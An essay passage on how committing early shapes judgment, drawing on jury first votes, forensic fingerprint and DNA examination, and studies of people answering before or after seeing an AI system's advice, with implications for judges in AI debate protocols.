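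First votes predict verdicts. Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and found that the majority on the first ballot got its way more than 90% of the time. Strong evidence would produce the same pattern by persuading most jurors before they vote and the rest afterwards, so the finding doesn't establish that jurors become committed to their first votes. In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Hannaford-Agor, Garvey and colleagues studied about 3,000 jurors in four large American cities and found that jurors were more likely to vote guilty at first when the evidence was stronger.

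Deliberation can also overturn a first vote. *Hung Juries* compares some real trials to the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a single juror gradually wins over the other eleven. It found this kind of reversal in more than 12% of the trials where a large majority of jurors initially favoured conviction. Nobody knows how many of these reversals were correct, because real trials offer no independent way to check the verdict.

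How jurors vote may matter as much as when they vote. If three or four jurors have doubts and the foreperson asks for a show of hands, each may wait for another to go first, and the jury never learns that it has a sizeable minority. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* therefore recommends a secret ballot, which also lets jurors change their minds later without anyone noticing. A panel of judges in an AI debate could likewise record their probabilities privately, and so get the information a first vote provides without dividing into camps.

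Some courts let jurors discuss a case among themselves during the trial. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* reports an experiment in which juries allowed to do this gave more weight to evidence presented after their discussion, whereas critics had feared that early discussion would lock in opinions. The rate of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that could discuss the case early and juries that could not. In the laboratory task with two runs of numbers, by contrast, people who made a choice midway gave the later run less weight. The results may differ because discussing a case is not the same as choosing a side. In both studies, an interruption changed how people weighed the evidence, so a protocol that pauses a debate to question the judge may alter the verdict.

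### Recording the trace before seeing the suspect's sample

Forensic examiners can protect themselves from bias by committing early. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a partial fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the authorities held him for two weeks. Spanish police then matched the print to another man. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) uses the case to show how expectations can mislead an examiner. The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI's examiners had begun to "find" features in the blurred print because they had seen them in Mayfield's clear one.

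The remedy is a fixed order of work. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone, marks and records its visible features, and only then looks at the suspect's print and compares the two. With a mixed DNA sample, the examiner likewise records which genetic variants are present before seeing the suspect's profile. The suspect's sample then cannot shape the initial description of the trace, and the record shows any later changes.

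A detective who names a suspect early commits to a conclusion and then interprets new evidence in light of it, whereas the examiner commits to a description of the evidence before there is any conclusion to defend. The locked notes that Tapwal and colleagues gave their model judges follow the same principle as the examiner's description.

In 2015, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues measured how often examiners revise such a record by asking 170 fingerprint examiners to mark features before and during a comparison. In about 90% of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted features after seeing the second print. Most of these matches were correct, and a clear print can legitimately draw attention to a faint detail that the examiner missed. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features during the comparison. Banning revisions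 would have prevented that error but also ruled out some correct matches. If examiners may revise but must document their changes, they can still make those correct matches, and a reviewer can see which matches to distrust.

The study shows how much a second print can change an examiner's reading of the first. It does not show how many errors examiners avoid by recording the trace first, because it did not compare examiners who had to do this with others who did not. Recording the trace first also does not protect against other sources of bias, such as hearing that the suspect has confessed.

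### Answering before seeing an AI system's advice

A person who works with an AI system can record an answer before seeing the system's answer. As in the fingerprint laboratory, the hope is that the suggestion won't influence the person's judgment. But like the detective, the person has then committed to a conclusion and may defend it against good advice.

Fogliato and colleagues found signs of this in 2022 among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to enter a provisional finding before seeing the AI system's were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

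Relying less on advice raises accuracy only when the advice is bad. Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system and varied whether they saw its advice before or after making their own judgment. Wrong advice made people less accurate, especially when they saw it before judging for themselves.

In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with an AI system. With one procedure, they gave their own assessment before seeing the system's, and with another, the system went first. In both, the system then summarized where the two assessments agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 82% on average when they went first and 85% when the system did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average with conventional resources was 75%. The system alone scored 90%, so in either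 order the clinicians would have done better on average by adopting its answers.

Whether people should answer first therefore depends on how often the system is wrong and whether they can tell when it is. The clinicians in the diagnostic trial had real expertise to record, while a judge in scalable oversight may have almost none. People in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues did worse than chance before reading a debate and still improved afterwards, so a poor first answer did not prevent them from learning. But because everyone answered first, the experiment cannot show whether they would have learned more without committing to an answer beforehand.
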